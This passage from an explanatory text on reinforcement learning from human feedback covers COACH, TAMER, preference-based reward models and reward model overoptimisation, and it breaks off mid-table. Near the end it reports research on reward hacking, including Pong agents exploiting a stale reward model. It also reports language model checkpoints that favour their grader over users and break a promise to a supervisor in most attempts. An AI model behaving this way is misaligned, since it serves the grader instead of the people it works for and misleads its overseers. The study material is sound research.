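A trainer who followed the advantage function would give balanced feedback. Real trainers give more reward than punishment, and Knox and colleagues found this again in every group of both their Tetris experiments. Ho and colleagues' participants also kept rewarding a dog that behaved perfectly, although under the advantage function those rewards should have dropped to 0. The advantage function matches the direction in which feedback changes better than it matches the actual values.

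*Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (Poole and Lee, 2021) describes policy dependence as an advantage of human input, because a person can respond to bad behaviour that appears during training. Policy dependence also means that feedback goes out of date. If an agent stored the +5 for the middle action and learned from it again after mastering the best action, it would be learning from praise that the trainer would no longer give.

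### A person in place of the critic

COACH, or Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans, is MacGlashan and colleagues' algorithm for learning from this kind of feedback. It starts from policy gradient methods, which describe the policy by a list of adjustable numbers $\theta$ and change them in whatever direction increases the expected return $\rho$. A standard result, the policy gradient theorem, gives that direction:

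$$\nabla_\theta \rho = \sum_{s,a} d^\pi(s)\,Q^\pi(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \pi(s,a).$$

Here $\nabla_\theta$ is the rate of change with respect to each number in $\theta$, and $d^\pi(s)$ measures how often the agent visits the state $s$, with later visits discounted. Under this formula, the agent makes an action more likely in proportion to its value.

An agent cannot add up every state and action, but it can use the ones it meets. It takes common actions more often than rare ones, so it has to divide each update by the probability of the action to correct for this. The update after one step is

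$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\frac{\nabla_\theta \pi(s,a)}{\pi(s,a)}\,f,$$

where $\alpha$ is a learning rate and $f$ is a number whose average is the action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$.

The agent may subtract from $Q^\pi(s,a)$ any quantity $v(s)$ that does not depend on the action. The probabilities in a state always add up to 1, so

$$\sum_a \nabla_\theta \pi(s,a)\,v(s) = v(s)\,\nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi(s,a) = v(s)\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0,$$

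and the subtraction has no effect on the average update. If $v(s)$ is the state value, $f$ becomes an estimate of the advantage.

The prosthetic arm's controller got its estimate of the advantage from its critic, whose error equals the advantage on average once the critic's values are accurate. If people's feedback is already an estimate of the advantage, the agent needs no critic. COACH uses the trainer's signal as $f$.

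Suppose the corridor robot has a single number $\theta$, and steps towards the door with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. The fraction in the update is then $1-p$ for a step towards the door and $-p$ for a step away, where $p$ is the current probability of stepping towards it. With $\theta = 0$ and $\alpha = 1$, the robot learns as follows:

1. It steps towards the door, which it had a probability of 0.5 of doing, and the trainer gives +1. $\theta$ rises by $0.5 \times 1$ to 0.5, and the probability rises to 0.62.
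2. It steps away, and the trainer gives −0.5. $\theta$ changes by $-0.62 \times -0.5 = 0.31$, so it rises to 0.81, and the probability rises to 0.69.
3. It steps towards the door, and the trainer says nothing. Since $f = 0$, nothing changes.

When feedback is a comparison with current behaviour, no feedback naturally means that the step was about as good as usual. A satisfied trainer can stop giving feedback, and the robot keeps what it has learned.

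The derivation also makes generous feedback less of a problem. If a trainer adds 1 to every signal, whatever the action, the extra amount counts as part of $v(s)$ and cancels on average. It may not cancel within a single run. A robot that happened to step away first and received a generous +0.5 would become more likely to step away again, and only later feedback would correct this.

### What the convergence result assumes

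MacGlashan and colleagues show that COACH converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change can improve. This requires the trainer's feedback on each action to equal, on average, $Q^\pi(s,a)$ minus an amount that is the same for every action in that state. The action values must also belong to one fixed task, so the trainer may reward different actions at different times only because the agent's behaviour has changed.

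The trainer also has to know the agent's policy, which a person can only estimate by watching. Ho and colleagues' second garden experiment gives some evidence that people can do this. After each game day, 37 people rated the dog's ability and its improvement since the day before. A script controlled the share of the dog's moves that were random. Ratings of ability followed this hidden setting with an average correlation of 0.93, and ratings of improvement followed its daily changes with a correlation of 0.85. But this shows only that people can judge a learner's overall level on a nine-tile grid. COACH needs an estimate for each state, and a robot may be good at one part of a task and bad at another.

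A more demanding condition is that feedback must reflect $Q^\pi$, the value of an action if the agent then follows its current policy, faults included. Suppose the trainer cares only about the robot leaving, and the robot always turns back when it is two steps from the door. Stepping from $s = 3$ to $s = 2$ then achieves nothing because the robot will immediately return, so the trainer should give the step no credit. Most people would probably praise it because it is the right move. COACH may still learn from this praise, but the convergence result does not cover it.

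### Traces and delays

A robot that chooses an action many times a second creates two practical difficulties. The trainer cannot comment on every action, and each comment arrives late. MacGlashan and colleagues' working version, Real-time COACH, handles the first with an eligibility trace, a running record of recent actions in which older ones gradually fade. It handles the second with a delay setting $d$, the number of steps between an action and the trainer's response to it. At each step the agent computes

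$$e \leftarrow \lambda e + \frac{\nabla_\theta \pi(s_{t-d},a_{t-d})}{\pi(s_{t-d},a_{t-d})}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha f e.$$

The decay rate $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\lambda = 0$, a signal affects only the action taken $d$ steps ago. At $\lambda = 0.95$, it also affects earlier actions, and its strength falls by 5% with each step back. The agent can keep several traces with different decay rates, and the trainer chooses between them, for example by pressing different buttons. Rapid presses add up to a stronger signal, as they did for the frog in the maze.

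Traces let COACH learn from the corridor trainer who gives +1 only at the door. With $\lambda = 0$, only the last step would receive credit. With $\lambda = 0.9$ and no delay, the four steps of a direct walk receive 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1, the same numbers Q-learning reached after four walks.

For the trainer who comments on every step, a long trace can bring the positive circuit back. Suppose the robot is one step from the door, steps back, returns and leaves. The step back receives

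$$-0.5 + \lambda + \lambda^2,$$

which is 1.35 at $\lambda = 0.95$, while leaving at once receives only 1. The expression is the one that made a reward-maximising robot pace, with $\lambda$ in place of the discount factor. True advantages would not cause this, because the agent's later advantages average 0 whatever it did before, so a trace would add only noise. A designer who uses a long trace is therefore relying on the trainer to give comparisons, or to use the trace only for outcomes.

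### A test with simulated trainers

MacGlashan and colleagues compared three algorithms on a simulated 8 by 5 grid to test the effect of different kinds of trainer feedback. The agent started in one corner and had to reach an adjacent corner without walking through the cells between them. A program gave the feedback, following one of three rules. The researchers ran each combination of algorithm and rule 99 times and measured how many steps the agent took to reach the goal.

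| Simulated feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes only: +5 at the goal, −1 in a cell to avoid | Learned well | Could fail | Did badly without a trace |
| Outcomes, plus +1 for each correct action | Failed, because it avoided finishing | Did slightly better than COACH | Learned well |
| Advantage over the agent's current policy | Struggled for most of training | Never improved in 29% of runs | Learned best |

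COACH did badly with feedback on outcomes because it had no eligibility trace. When a trace with $\lambda = 0.9$ was added, it learned reasonable behaviour, although more slowly than Q-learning. COACH was therefore the only one of the three algorithms that could handle every kind of feedback, provided $\lambda$ was set appropriately.

The comparison with TAMER is less reliable. MacGlashan and colleagues print an update for TAMER in which the agent adds a fraction of each signal to its estimate, whereas Knox and Stone's agent moves its estimate towards the signal. With the printed update, repeated praise would make the estimate grow without limit, so the simulated agent's failures may not carry over to the original algorithm. The simulated trainer also knew the agent's exact policy and calculated the advantage perfectly, which no person could do.

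### Training a TurtleBot

The researchers then tried Real-time COACH on a TurtleBot robot with a camera. Every 33 milliseconds, the robot chose whether to move forward or backward, turn in either direction, or do nothing. It recognised a pink ball and a cylinder with an orange top using hand-designed image features. The trainer, one of the paper's co-authors, gave feedback of +1, −1 or +4 by pressing buttons on a games controller. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended COACH to deep neural networks.

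The trace gives some credit to the intended action even when the trainer responds later than the delay setting allows for. The delay was 6 steps, or about 0.2 seconds, which is at the short end of the usual range for human responses. The +1 and −1 signals used a trace with $\lambda = 0.95$. If the trainer took 0.8 seconds to respond, the intended action was about 18 steps earlier than the delay allowed for, but it still received $0.95^{18} \approx 0.40$ of the signal. The +4 button used $\lambda = 0.9999$, so an action two minutes old still received about 70% of the signal.

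The trainer taught the robot five behaviours:

- Push–pull: approach the ball when it is far away and back off when it is near.
- Hide: back away from a near ball and turn away from a distant one.
- Ball following: go to the ball.
- Alternate: go back and forth between the ball and the cylinder.
- Cylinder navigation: go to the cylinder.

With COACH, the robot learned each of these behaviours in under two minutes, including the time the trainer spent checking the result. For "alternate", the trainer taught the robot to approach the ball and turn away when close, then did the same with the cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot moved between them. For cylinder navigation, the trainer used lure training. The robot first learned to follow the ball, which the trainer then used to lead it to the cylinder. A single press of +4 reinforced the whole sequence of turning, approaching and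 stopping, and the robot then went to the cylinder without the ball.

TAMER learned the first three behaviours but neither of the last two. It failed to learn from the lure because it credits feedback only to actions within the last second or so. It also tended to forget earlier lessons, and the trainer had to repeat them.

This demonstration shows that the method can work on a real robot, but it is much weaker evidence that the method works better than TAMER. One expert did all the training, and the researchers report no repeated trials. The trainer also used diminishing returns and differential feedback throughout. COACH was designed for these strategies, and they conflict with TAMER's assumptions. The robot used a variant of the update that directly changes its preferences between actions, because it learned faster that way, so the derivation above does not apply exactly.

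### How faint praise makes TAMER forget

To find out why TAMER forgot, MacGlashan and colleagues set up a case in which it did so consistently. The robot had to stay still whenever the ball was present and move forward when it saw only the cylinder. The trainer first taught it to stay still by giving many rapid presses, which added up to a large reward, and then taught it to move forward when the cylinder was alone. When both objects appeared, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer rewarded this with a single press, it moved forward.

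Suppose the model predicts 5 for staying when both objects are in view, and 3 for moving forward. A TAMER agent treats the single press as a new measurement of how good staying is, and moves its estimate towards it. With a step size of 0.6, the estimate becomes

$$5 + 0.6 \times (1 - 5) = 2.6,$$

which is below 3, so moving forward now has the higher prediction. Two quick presses would have left the estimate at 3.2 and the robot in its place. As with the corridor robot that switched from walking to crawling, the harm came from fainter praise, which people tend to give as an agent improves.

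In COACH, any positive signal for staying makes staying more likely. If the robot stays with probability 0.88, a reward of 1 in an update like the one in the corridor raises this to 0.89.

COACH has its own weakness when the trainer's praise does not taper off. Suppose a trainer keeps rewarding the corridor robot for crawling to the door, although walking would be better. Each reward makes crawling more likely, and the robot soon walks so rarely that the trainer has few chances to reward it for walking. COACH is safest with a trainer who compares each action with the robot's current behaviour, and so expects more as the robot improves. This trainer would start to punish crawling once it had become a habit, which would push the robot to try something else.

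### Discounting and episodic COACH

MacGlashan and colleagues' convergence result concerns trainers who compare actions with the current policy, but a designer cannot be sure of getting one. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, examined COACH with three kinds of feedback:

- Reward feedback is the immediate reward that defines the task, $f = R(s,a)$.
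- Policy feedback is 1 if the action matches the trainer's target policy and 0 if it does not.
- Advantage feedback is $f = A^\pi(s,a)$.

They conclude that COACH can behave suboptimally because it leaves out the discount factor $\gamma$. In their example, an agent can go left, for a reward of 4 followed by a reward of 10, or right, for an immediate reward of 10 and then nothing. Going left is worth $4 + 10\gamma$, so it is better only if $\gamma$ is above 0.6. COACH behaves as if $\gamma$ were 1, so it learns to go left even when $\gamma$ is below 0.6. It also gives an update at the tenth step of an episode the same weight as one at the start, although the return it should be increasing gives later steps less weight.

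The paper's summary extends this criticism to all three kinds of feedback, but its detailed analysis supports it only for reward and policy feedback. For advantage feedback, Shah and colleagues write that COACH should converge, for the reasons MacGlashan and colleagues give. This makes sense because a trainer who gives true advantages has already discounted future rewards.

Their remedy, episodic COACH, multiplies each update by $\gamma^t$, where $t$ counts the steps since the episode began, and keeps a trace that does not decay. They prove that it converges for all three kinds of feedback, again to a policy that may be only locally optimal. With reward feedback, its average update equals that of REINFORCE, a standard policy gradient algorithm that credits each action with the discounted return that followed it. With advantage feedback, later signals average 0, so on average the update credits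 each action only with its own advantage.

The designer now has to choose $\gamma$, which COACH did not require, and the result for policy feedback depends on whether the task ends. Shah and colleagues' proof gives the target policy an endless series of 1s, which no other policy can beat. In the corridor, the series stops at the door. A robot one step away gets 1 for leaving. If it steps back, returns, and repeats this forever, it gets 0 and 1 by turns, which is worth

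$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma^2} = \frac{0.9}{0.19} \approx 4.7$$

at $\gamma = 0.9$. The algorithm would increase the sum it was designed to increase, and the robot would pace. Sending the robot from the door straight back to its starting place would restore the endless series, as it did for Knox and Stone's frog.

This problem did not arise in Shah and colleagues' own test, on a simulated 10-by-10 grid. Episodic COACH and Q-learning did well with all three kinds of feedback, while TAMER did badly with reward feedback and had difficulty with advantage feedback. No people took part in the test, and Shah and colleagues note, citing Ho and colleagues, that human trainers do not typically give reward feedback.

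## Reward models learned from comparisons

In the approach that became dominant after 2017, a person watches two short video clips of an agent's behaviour and chooses the better one, instead of commenting on its actions one at a time. A program fits a reward function to many such choices, and the agent learns to maximise that function over a long horizon. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used this method to train deep neural networks to play video games and control simulated robots without giving them the score.

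### From choices to rewards

Suppose a program has an estimate $\hat{r}(s,a)$ of the reward for each state and action. It adds up these estimates over a clip $\sigma$ to get a total, $\hat{R}(\sigma)$. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, turns two totals into the probability that a person will prefer the first clip:

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{e^{\hat{R}(\sigma^1)}}{e^{\hat{R}(\sigma^1)} + e^{\hat{R}(\sigma^2)}}.$$

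Only the difference between the totals matters. Elo ratings in chess work similarly, since the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins.

Suppose the robot in the corridor steps towards the door twice in clip A, and steps towards it and then away in clip B. The current reward estimates are 0.5 for a step towards the door and −0.5 for a step away, so the totals are 1 and 0. The model predicts that a person will choose A with probability $e/(e+1) \approx 0.73$. If the person chooses A, the program adjusts its estimates to make that choice more probable. With a step size of 1, each estimate moves by $1 - 0.73 = 0.27$, to 0.77 and −0.77. The predicted probability rises to 0.82.

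The person does not indicate which step made clip A better, so the model has to learn this from many comparisons. But response times no longer matter, because the clips are recordings and a late answer cannot be credited to the wrong action.

Comparisons between clips of equal length do not determine the overall level of the rewards. If the program added 1 to every estimate, both totals would rise by 2 and the prediction would stay at 0.82. Yet that constant could give the corridor robot a positive circuit. Christiano and colleagues scaled the rewards to an average of 0. They also removed episodes of variable length from their tasks, so that the agent could not learn from the endings that, for example, falling over is bad. This change also meant that the agent could not gain from a constant reward by prolonging an episode, much as in Knox and Stone's continuing maze.

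The formula also implies that people almost never make mistakes when one clip is far better. Christiano and colleagues assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, which changes the prediction to $0.9P + 0.05$. The predicted chance of the "wrong" answer is then at least 5%, however large the difference between the clips, so a single mistaken answer cannot distort the rewards too much. People could also answer "tie", which the program treated as half a vote for each clip, or "can't tell", which it discarded.

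### Preference learning before 2017

Researchers had already tried learning from preferences on smaller problems. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) developed *APRIL* with robot swarms in mind. A swarm's designer knows what the whole group should do, but can hardly write a reward function for one robot or demonstrate its part. An expert can still often tell which of two attempts went better.

In the method Akrour and colleagues had developed, the robot demonstrates a policy and the expert ranks it against the best one so far. The robot represents each demonstration by the share of time it spent in various sensor and motor states. It chooses weights for these states that give the preferred demonstration the higher weighted average, then looks for a policy that should score better still. *APRIL* added a way of choosing demonstrations to make each ranking as useful as possible. A couple of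 dozen rankings were enough to learn a competent policy in Mountain Car and in a simulated cancer treatment task.

Johannes Fürnkranz's group studied preferences between actions. As Akrour and colleagues describe it, the agent tries each action in a state, then follows its current policy to the end, and ranks the actions by their outcomes. Like an advantage, this ranking depends on the current policy.

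Christiano and colleagues took the idea of comparing short clips from Wilson and colleagues (2012), who had assumed that the reward measured the distance to an unknown target policy and had tested their method only on simulated answers. The rule Christiano and colleagues used to choose which clips to show resembles one by Daniel and colleagues (2014), which was based on the uncertainty of the reward estimate. Because short clips saved time, Christiano and colleagues could collect about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group with less than ten times as much human time.

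### Atari games and simulated robots

Three processes ran side by side in their system:

1. The agent acted and used reinforcement learning to collect as much predicted reward as it could.
2. A program selected pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, from the agent's behaviour and sent them to a person.
3. The program refitted the reward model to the person's answers, which changed the rewards that the agent was learning from.

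The discount factor was 0.995 for the robots and 0.99 for the Atari games. At 15 steps a second, a reward ten seconds ahead in an Atari game still counted for $0.99^{150} \approx 0.22$ of its undiscounted value.

| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robotics tasks | 700 per task | Nearly as good as learning from the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 per game | Substantial learning in most games, often below the level reached with the true score |
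| One-legged robot doing backflips | 900 | Lands upright and repeats the flip |
| Two-legged robot running on one leg | 800 | Moves forward on one leg |
| Driving level with other cars in the game Enduro | about 1,300 | Stays level for much of the time, but changes in the background confuse it |

Contractors who did not know the algorithm made most of the comparisons for the standard tasks, which took between 30 minutes and 5 hours each. The researchers made the comparisons for the three new behaviours and for two of the robotics tasks.

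In most games, agents trained on human answers did as well as or slightly worse than agents trained on the same number of simulated answers based on the true score. In Qbert, the agent trained by people never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to judge. In Enduro, the agent trained by people did better than one that learned from the true score. An agent exploring at random seldom overtakes another car, but people preferred clips in which it came closer to doing so. Each result with human answers comes from a single run, so small differences between games mean little.

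Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that TAMER also learns a reward function, but in much simpler settings where an agent can learn the policy quickly. They objected that COACH and the prosthetic arm's controller learn only while a trainer is giving feedback, which seemed infeasible for games that require thousands of hours of experience. Both objections concern scale, and they did not discuss MacGlashan and colleagues' finding that feedback depends on how the agent has been behaving.

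Contractors were told to choose the clip in which "better things happen", considering only what they saw in the clips and ignoring how the agent had got into that situation. Unlike a TAMER trainer, they were to leave out later consequences, which the learning algorithm adds up itself. The designers therefore asked people to fit their feedback to the algorithm, although people may still judge clips in other ways.

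### The six readings compared

| Reading | What the signal refers to | Can it depend on the current policy? | How far ahead the agent maximises it | When the person must be present | What silence means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward to maximise | The latest action and, through learned values, earlier ones | No | As far as γ allows, usually 0.7 to 0.99 | While the agent learns | A reward of 0 |
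| Advice | The next action, or a change to the last one | Yes, because it responds to what the agent is doing | Not at all; only a task reward looks ahead | While the agent acts, except for written rules | No advice |
| Judgement to predict (TAMER) | An action in the last second or so | No | Only to the next judgement | Until the predictions are good enough | Nothing in the original version, 0 in a later one |
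| Evidence about the right action (Advise, SABL) | Whether an action was right | No | Not at all; planning uses a task reward or an inferred goal | While the agent acts, or later with recordings | Nothing in Advise; approval or criticism in SABL, depending on the trainer |
| Comparison with current behaviour (COACH) | An action, compared with what the agent usually does | Yes | Not at all, unless the trace is long | Throughout learning | About as good as usual |
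| Reward model from comparisons | Which of two clips is better | No | Far, with γ at 0.99 or 0.995 | From time to time, after the agent has acted | No data; a tie is a separate answer |

The approach in the last row combines a learned reward model, as in TAMER, with a long horizon, as in the prosthetic arm's controller. Knox and Stone had already combined the two in VI-TAMER, which planned at γ = 0.99 with a model of a trainer's key presses. Christiano and colleagues learned rewards from comparisons instead of key presses, and worked on a far larger scale.

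### Reasons for the change

The clearest gain was in human time per step of the agent's experience. An Atari run lasted 50 million steps, or more than 900 hours of play at 15 steps a second, which no trainer could have watched in full. The 5,500 pairs of clips showed 275,000 of those steps, about 0.5%. The researchers estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours and would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing.

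This advantage matters only when the agent needs that many steps. A TAMER trainer has to watch everything the agent does, but training may last only a quarter of an hour, so the older methods can take less human time in total.

Comparisons also suit goals that a trainer can recognise but cannot teach one step at a time. Few people could say whether any one of the many small changes of joint force in a backflip was right, but they can easily see which of two jumps looks more like a backflip. When Christiano and colleagues replaced the clips in the robotics tasks with single moments, performance fell sharply, and they estimated that matching the earlier results would have required many more comparisons. Longer clips gave more information per clip but less per frame, so they looked for the shortest clip that people could grasp without extra thinking time.

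The researchers asked for comparisons mainly because they found that people could compare clips consistently much more easily than they could score them, especially in the robotics tasks. They published no measurements of this, but there is good reason to expect it. If a trainer becomes stricter and marks every clip down by half a point, the choice between two clips stays the same. The same change can make a TAMER agent abandon a good action after faint praise.

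Christiano and colleagues tested comparisons against scores using a simulated judge that knew the true reward. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, while neither method was consistently better on the Atari games. Human inconsistency cannot explain the difference on the robot tasks, because the simulated judge's answers were always consistent. Christiano and colleagues attributed the difference to rewards that varied widely in size, which made the scores hard for a network to fit.

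### The older signals with deep networks

The change also coincided with the spread of deep networks, which can learn directly from images. If the networks were the main reason for the better results, they should also improve results with the older signals. Two groups tried using deep networks with those signals.

*Deep TAMER* kept TAMER's way of choosing actions but predicted the trainer's ratings with a deep network. The network's input was the last two screens of the Atari game Bowling, or 51,200 numbers, far too many to learn to interpret from a few hundred key presses of feedback. The researchers therefore first trained part of the network, on screens from random play, to compress each input into 100 numbers. Human feedback trained only the small network that took those numbers as input. The program also stored the feedback and learned from it repeatedly, so that each signal had more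 effect.

Nine people each trained an agent for 15 minutes after a 10-minute practice session, giving roughly 1,000 signals. Six of the agents bowled better than their trainers, and the average score passed that of a professional game tester. Five other people used the original TAMER on the same game screens, and their agents learned nothing useful, probably because its simple linear model could not handle images. Standard deep reinforcement learning agents, which learned from the game's score, had reached only 35 to 70 points out of 270 after days of training.

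Bowling suits this method well because the player has only four actions and sees the result of a throw within seconds, while the score comes too rarely to help an ordinary learner much. The researchers tested no other game, so their results do not show how well the method would work in a task with longer-term consequences.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) did the same for COACH in Minecraft. Its agent, Deep COACH, saw a room of 10 by 10 squares and could go forward, turn left or turn right. It had to walk to a gold block in the middle in one task and patrol the edge clockwise in the other. Training took 10 to 15 minutes and fewer than 100 signals.

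Reusing stored feedback is riskier for COACH than for TAMER, because the trainer's feedback refers to the agent's policy at the time, which may have changed since. Deep COACH stored short stretches of experience, each ending in a feedback signal. When it reused one, it weighted each action by the action's current probability divided by its probability at the time. This corrects for changes in how often the agent takes the action, but not for changes in how the trainer would judge it. Deep COACH also kept the action probabilities close together so that a few signals could visibly change the agent's behavior.

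| Algorithm | Walking to the block | Patrolling the room |
|---|---|---|
| Deep COACH | Learned reliably | Learned, with brief lapses that it usually corrected |
| Deep TAMER | Learned reliably | Stopped often, and sometimes forgot the task for good |
| COACH without a deep policy network | Often failed to arrive | Found no regular route |

Two of the researchers did all the training. They slowed the game's clock to a fifth of its normal speed so they had time to react, and ran only five trials of the first task and three of the second. They had also spent a long time tuning the settings. The comparison with Deep TAMER is therefore weak, but the experiment shows that a deep network can learn from policy-dependent feedback. A simple reward function could also easily produce the wrong behavior in the patrol task. Arumugam and colleagues point out that an ordinary agent with a reward for each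 corner would just wait in one.

Deep networks alone do not explain the change, since they helped the older signals too. However, none of these studies tried both live feedback and comparisons on the same task. According to *Deep TAMER*, the main practical difference is whether a simulator is available. Christiano and colleagues' agent needed about 10 million simulated steps while people were answering questions, too many for a physical robot. Games and, later, language models can produce new behaviour quickly enough.

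People still correct robots as they act. Welte and Rayyes (2025), in *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation*, consider such corrections promising for robot hands, where data are hard to collect. The demand on a person's attention remains a problem. Muraleedharan and Anamika (2025), in *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, tried to reduce it by having a simulated robot arm ask for help only when its progress stalled. The arm always succeeded with about half as many requests as one that asked at every step. But asking at random did just as well with slightly fewer requests, and the help came from a program, not a person.

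### When the agent exploits the model

An agent that maximises a learned reward can find behaviour that the reward model rates too highly. Christiano and colleagues saw this when they collected all the comparisons at the start of training and never updated the model. In Pong, a simple form of table tennis, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win them. They repeated the same sequence of shots in endless volleys.

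The early clips came from an untrained agent, which would have often missed the ball and rarely played a long rally. The model had learned only part of the true reward, and as the agent improved, it reached situations where the missing part mattered. In the normal version of the system, people would have seen the volleys and could have preferred clips in which the agent scored. For Atari, the program also kept only the latest 3,000 comparisons so that the model would keep up with the agent. The robot pacing the corridor has a different problem, because its model can be accurate.

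#### Measurements in language models

Developers later trained language models using comparisons between two written answers instead of two clips. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how far a developer can optimise a language model against a learned reward model before its answers get worse. Human judgements would have cost too much, so a large reward model supplied the "true" scores instead. The researchers trained smaller reward models on its comparisons and then selected answers that the smaller models rated highly.

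They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when a policy is the same as the original one and grows as the two differ more. With $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$, the true score followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

when a program generated $n$ answers and kept the one with the highest predicted reward. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. With reinforcement learning, the formula was $R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$. In both cases the true score first rises and then falls.

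For example, let $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$. The true score peaks at $d = 2$, where it is $2 \times (1 - 0.5) = 1$. The KL divergence for this kind of selection is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so the program reaches the peak when it chooses the best of about 150 answers. If it chose the best of 22,000 instead, $d$ would be 3 and the true score would drop to 0.75, although the predicted reward would be higher.

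Larger reward models and more data gave better true scores, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. To keep a language model close to its starting point, developers often reduce its reward by a penalty for KL divergence from that point. In these experiments the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early, and did not improve the true score at a given KL divergence. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their settings.

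The problem also occurs in methods that skip the separate reward model and adjust the language model directly to fit people's choices. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with another language model judging the answers. Correcting for answer length did not stop the decline and may have made it worse.

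Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much extra data helps. In their model, the best possible improvement grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\,K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\log M$ from 6.4 to 12.6, so 500 times as much data increases the attainable gain by only about 40%. A developer who collects more data should likewise let the policy move only a little further from its starting point.

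They tested the formula over this range with three sizes of reward model, and it explained 95 to 99% of the variation in the best true score. For the smallest model, a curve in $\log M$ fitted about as well as one in $\sqrt{\log M}$. The experiments therefore show that gains slow sharply, but leave the exact rate less certain. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a reward model in place of people, and they selected among existing answers without training a policy.

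These limits apply to comparisons collected in advance. Fresh feedback on the latest behaviour should help, as it did in Pong. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), Wolf and colleagues found that repeatedly retraining a language model's reward model slows the decline, but that each round brings a smaller gain.

The faults are often simple. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, lists repetitive, wordy and stylistically exaggerated answers. It adds that a reward model can fit people's choices well and still be a poor target for optimisation, because optimisation changes which answers the model has to judge.

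#### Models that aim at the grader

A TAMER agent is designed to predict its trainer's judgement and act on the prediction. A language model may learn to do something similar through reinforcement learning. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader in the paper's experiments is a program that scores code, not a reward model fitted to human comparisons.

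Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that serves its users and a model that serves its grader behave alike whenever the users and the grader prefer the same thing. Højmark and colleagues told the two apart by changing a model's beliefs. They trained two copies of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred double quotation marks in code and the company's leadership preferred single ones. In the other copy's documents, the preferences were reversed. If both copies followed the grader, they would use different quotation marks in their code.

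The researchers applied this test to four checkpoints, or saved stages, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, the company's leadership and an invented European law. Their choices changed little in conflicts that did not involve the grader. The increase was clear in two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed in the other two.

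They also tested honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could then complete the work only by breaking the promise. These are the shares of attempts in which it did so:

| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The researchers compare such rates by their log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, because a rate near 0 or 100% has little room to move. On that scale, the gap between the two beliefs grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. But the late checkpoint already broke its promise at nearly the 87% rate before seeing any of the documents, so believing that the grader rewarded finished work did not make it much less honest, while believing that the grader rewarded honesty made it far more honest.

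Training a model to cheat on tests had a similar effect. In gpt-oss-120b, a model with downloadable weights, the average shift towards the grader's preferred coding style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

New comparisons can correct the Pong agent because its volleys look wrong to anyone who watches them. They would help less with a reward-seeking model that correctly predicts what its grader will reward, since its answers would be rated highly whenever someone checked them. Højmark and colleagues argue more generally that training has nothing to penalise in a model that anticipates its grader well.

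## Whether preference comparisons also judge the policy

Christiano and colleagues' formula assumes that people compare clips by the total reward in each. But someone who sees a robot walk away from the door may reject that clip because walking away was a mistake, regardless of the reward lost during the clip. That person would be judging the robot's decisions, as TAMER trainers did when they pressed a key. Bradley Knox, who had developed TAMER with Peter Stone, began making this argument with new colleagues in 2022.

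### Summed reward and regret

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people compare clips by regret, which measures how far each clip departs from the best possible behaviour. Let $V^*$ and $Q^*$ be the state and action values of an agent that follows an optimal policy. The regret of a clip $\sigma$ is

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big] = -\sum_t A^*(s_t,a_t).$$

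The optimal advantage $A^*$ is 0 for a best action and negative for any other. The probability that a person chooses a clip has the same Bradley–Terry form as before, with negative regret in place of summed reward.

If each action always has the same effect and $\gamma = 1$, the values in the middle of the clip cancel, which leaves

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big[\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big].$$

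This version shows that the summed-reward model leaves out how good the situation is at the start and end of the clip.

In the corridor, suppose the trainer's aim amounts to a hidden reward of −1 for every step until the robot leaves. The best return from $s$ steps away is then $-s$. The trainer compares two clips of two steps each:

| Clip | Summed reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|
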